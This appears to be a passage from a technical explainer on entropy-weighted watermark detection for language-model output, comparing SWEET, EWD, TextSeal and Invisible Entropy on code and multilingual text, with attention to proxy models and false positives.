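On generated news text, which has higher entropy than code, all three detectors found at least 98.5 percent of the watermarked text at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On the same programs, the other two detectors found much more of the watermarked code than the plain detector did, so its poor results on code were partly due to noise from forced tokens. But even EWD missed about half of the watermarked HumanEval code at the same false-positive rate.

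Such misses are likely because the programs are short. Human-written solutions to the problems in the SWEET tests average 57 tokens. If a fifth of those were free and 80 percent of the free ones were green, even a detector that identified the free tokens perfectly would have an average z of only 2.0, below the 1 percent threshold. A high entropy threshold discards useful tokens, which leaves even fewer to score. SWEET's detection rate peaked at a moderate threshold and declined at higher ones.

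Much of the remaining evidence in code is also easy to remove. Variable names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens, and SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8 when the researchers renamed all the variables. In one example from Fernandez and colleagues, the watermarked version of a function that identifies non-prime numbers differed mainly in its names, such as "result" for "verdict". Its p-value was 0.0033, too high to trigger a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

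### Weights for a sampling watermark

TextSeal, the watermark from Sander and colleagues, weights the scores of a Gumbel-max watermark according to entropy H:

w = 0.1 + 0.9 · (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min),

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropy in the text. The detector multiplies each token's score by its weight and calculates a p-value that takes the weights into account. On answers of up to 400 tokens from Qwen3.5-27B, weighting lowered the median p-value from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁸·² when the generator itself supplied the entropies.

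Because the formula rescales entropy within each text, the weights range from 0.1 to 1 even if the model was nearly certain of every token. Tokens with entropies between 0.00001 and 0.0002 would then get very different weights, although none of them contains useful evidence. Weighting helps only if the text has some tokens that the model had real choice in writing.

Gumbel-max sampling always gives the same answer to the same prompt and can get stuck in loops. To address this, TextSeal switches at random between two keys, using the second for 10 percent of tokens by default, and the detector combines the scores from both. According to the formulas, this keeps about 91 percent of the z-score that a single key would give.

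In a multilingual test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, TextSeal detected 63.3 percent of watermarked answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The answers averaged about 150 tokens, and the detection rate ranged from 51.0 percent in Japanese to 83.3 percent in Arabic. Sander and colleagues suggest that the detection rate likely varied because entropy per token differs between languages.

### Which model supplies the probabilities?

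A detector that uses entropy should ideally have the same model, prompt and sampling settings that produced the text. Otherwise, it may give weight to tokens that had almost no alternatives and discount tokens that had several plausible ones.

In the published tests, detection suffers most when the prompt is missing. In the EWD study, researchers replaced the original MBPP prompts with a generic request for a solution. Their F1 scores imply that, at a 5 percent false positive rate, detection fell from 74 to 45 percent for EWD and from 65 to 43 percent for SWEET's detector. The plain count stayed at 35 percent, so both methods lost about three quarters of their advantage over it.

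*Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed to let third parties check for a watermark without the original model. The detector converts the tokens back into text, so it can work with models that have different tokenizers. An embedding model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses them to predict whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold. The generator uses the same network to decide where to apply the watermark, so the generator and detector usually agree on where it is. The whole detector has 130 million parameters, compared with 15.5 billion for StarCoder.

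The table compares it with EWD detectors that use StarCoder models of different sizes. All detection rates were measured at false-positive rates below 5 percent, and the last column gives the share of watermarked programs that worked.

| Detector and source of entropy | HumanEval | MBPP | Working programs, HumanEval / MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWD, original 15.5-billion model | 78.0% | 67.8% | 29.5% / 29.3% |
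| EWD, 3-billion model | 77.8% | 60.2% | 29.5% / 29.3% |
| EWD, 1-billion model | 74.5% | 56.7% | 29.5% / 29.3% |
| Invisible Entropy, 130 million | 78.7% | 53.4% | 29.4% / 30.1% |
| Plain count, no model | 65.2% | 71.8% | 25.3% / 24.2% |

EWD scored between 0.2 and 11.1 percentage points lower when it used a smaller model. Invisible Entropy matched the original model on HumanEval but not on MBPP, even though Gu and colleagues had trained its network on MBPP. The plain count had the highest detection rate on MBPP, but its watermark settings broke more programs.

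A related model can be a good substitute for the original when calculating entropies. SWEET lost little when Llama 2 7B supplied the entropies for text from the 13-billion-parameter version, perhaps because both were trained on the same data. For TextSeal, a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to 4 bits gave a median p-value of about 10⁻⁶·², roughly 40 percent of the improvement the original model gave on a logarithmic scale. That comparison changed both size and precision, so it does not show how much either mattered.

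The formulas suggest that rounding alone has little effect. If each EWD weight has an independent random error of 10 percent, the average z falls by about 0.5 percent. A token with two candidates at 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61 nats, and a BF16 step of 0.125 in the logit gap changes that to 0.59 or 0.63. A fixed threshold of 0.6 could therefore include the token on one serving engine and exclude it on another, while a continuous weight would barely change. The entropy of forced tokens stays close to zero despite rounding.

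Truncation mainly affects tokens where the model had many plausible options. If a detector has only the 20 most likely candidates and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, the entropy it calculates can't exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats. It would underestimate the entropy of these tokens but still distinguish them from tokens where the model had almost no choice.

Assuming the wrong temperature could do more harm. Suppose the top token leads its only rival by one logit and the generator samples at a temperature of 0.2. The token's actual probability is 0.993, with an entropy of 0.04 nats, but a detector that assumes a temperature of 1 calculates an entropy of 0.58 nats and treats the token as if the model had a real choice.

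### False alarms on predictable text

Inaccurate entropy estimates mostly cause missed watermarks rather than false alarms. In text written without the key, a token's colour or secret number is unrelated to its entropy, and the weighted formulas already account for the weights. Sander and colleagues checked this on a million Wikipedia passages, using the 0.8-billion-parameter model to estimate the entropies, and the false-positive rate never exceeded the intended one.

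Choosing the threshold after looking at the colours is riskier. Invisible Entropy searches for an entropy threshold for each text, partly by tracking the number of green tokens. Gu and colleagues argue that the search does not affect false alarms, because the z-score of human text has the same distribution at every threshold. The argument holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but a search that depends on the colours could favour thresholds at which a high share of the counted tokens happens to be green.

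Repetition can also inflate the score. After "import numpy as", nearly every Python programmer writes "np". The key assigns "np" the same colour, green or red, every time that context recurs. If one such green token appears 20 times in a 200-token program, it adds about 10 to the surplus and 1.4 to z, although its colour was randomly assigned only once. Fernandez and colleagues therefore count each context only once. They also tested 50 keys on unwatermarked text and chose the one whose p-values were closest to the expected distribution.

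Passages that recur across many texts can cause repeated false positives even after the detector removes repeats within each text. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent may be correct on average over all keys, but a provider normally uses a fixed key. If a standard licence notice scores above the threshold under that key, the detector will flag it wherever it appears on its own. In a longer file, entropy weights reduce the risk because the model can predict the notice, so the detector gives it little weight.
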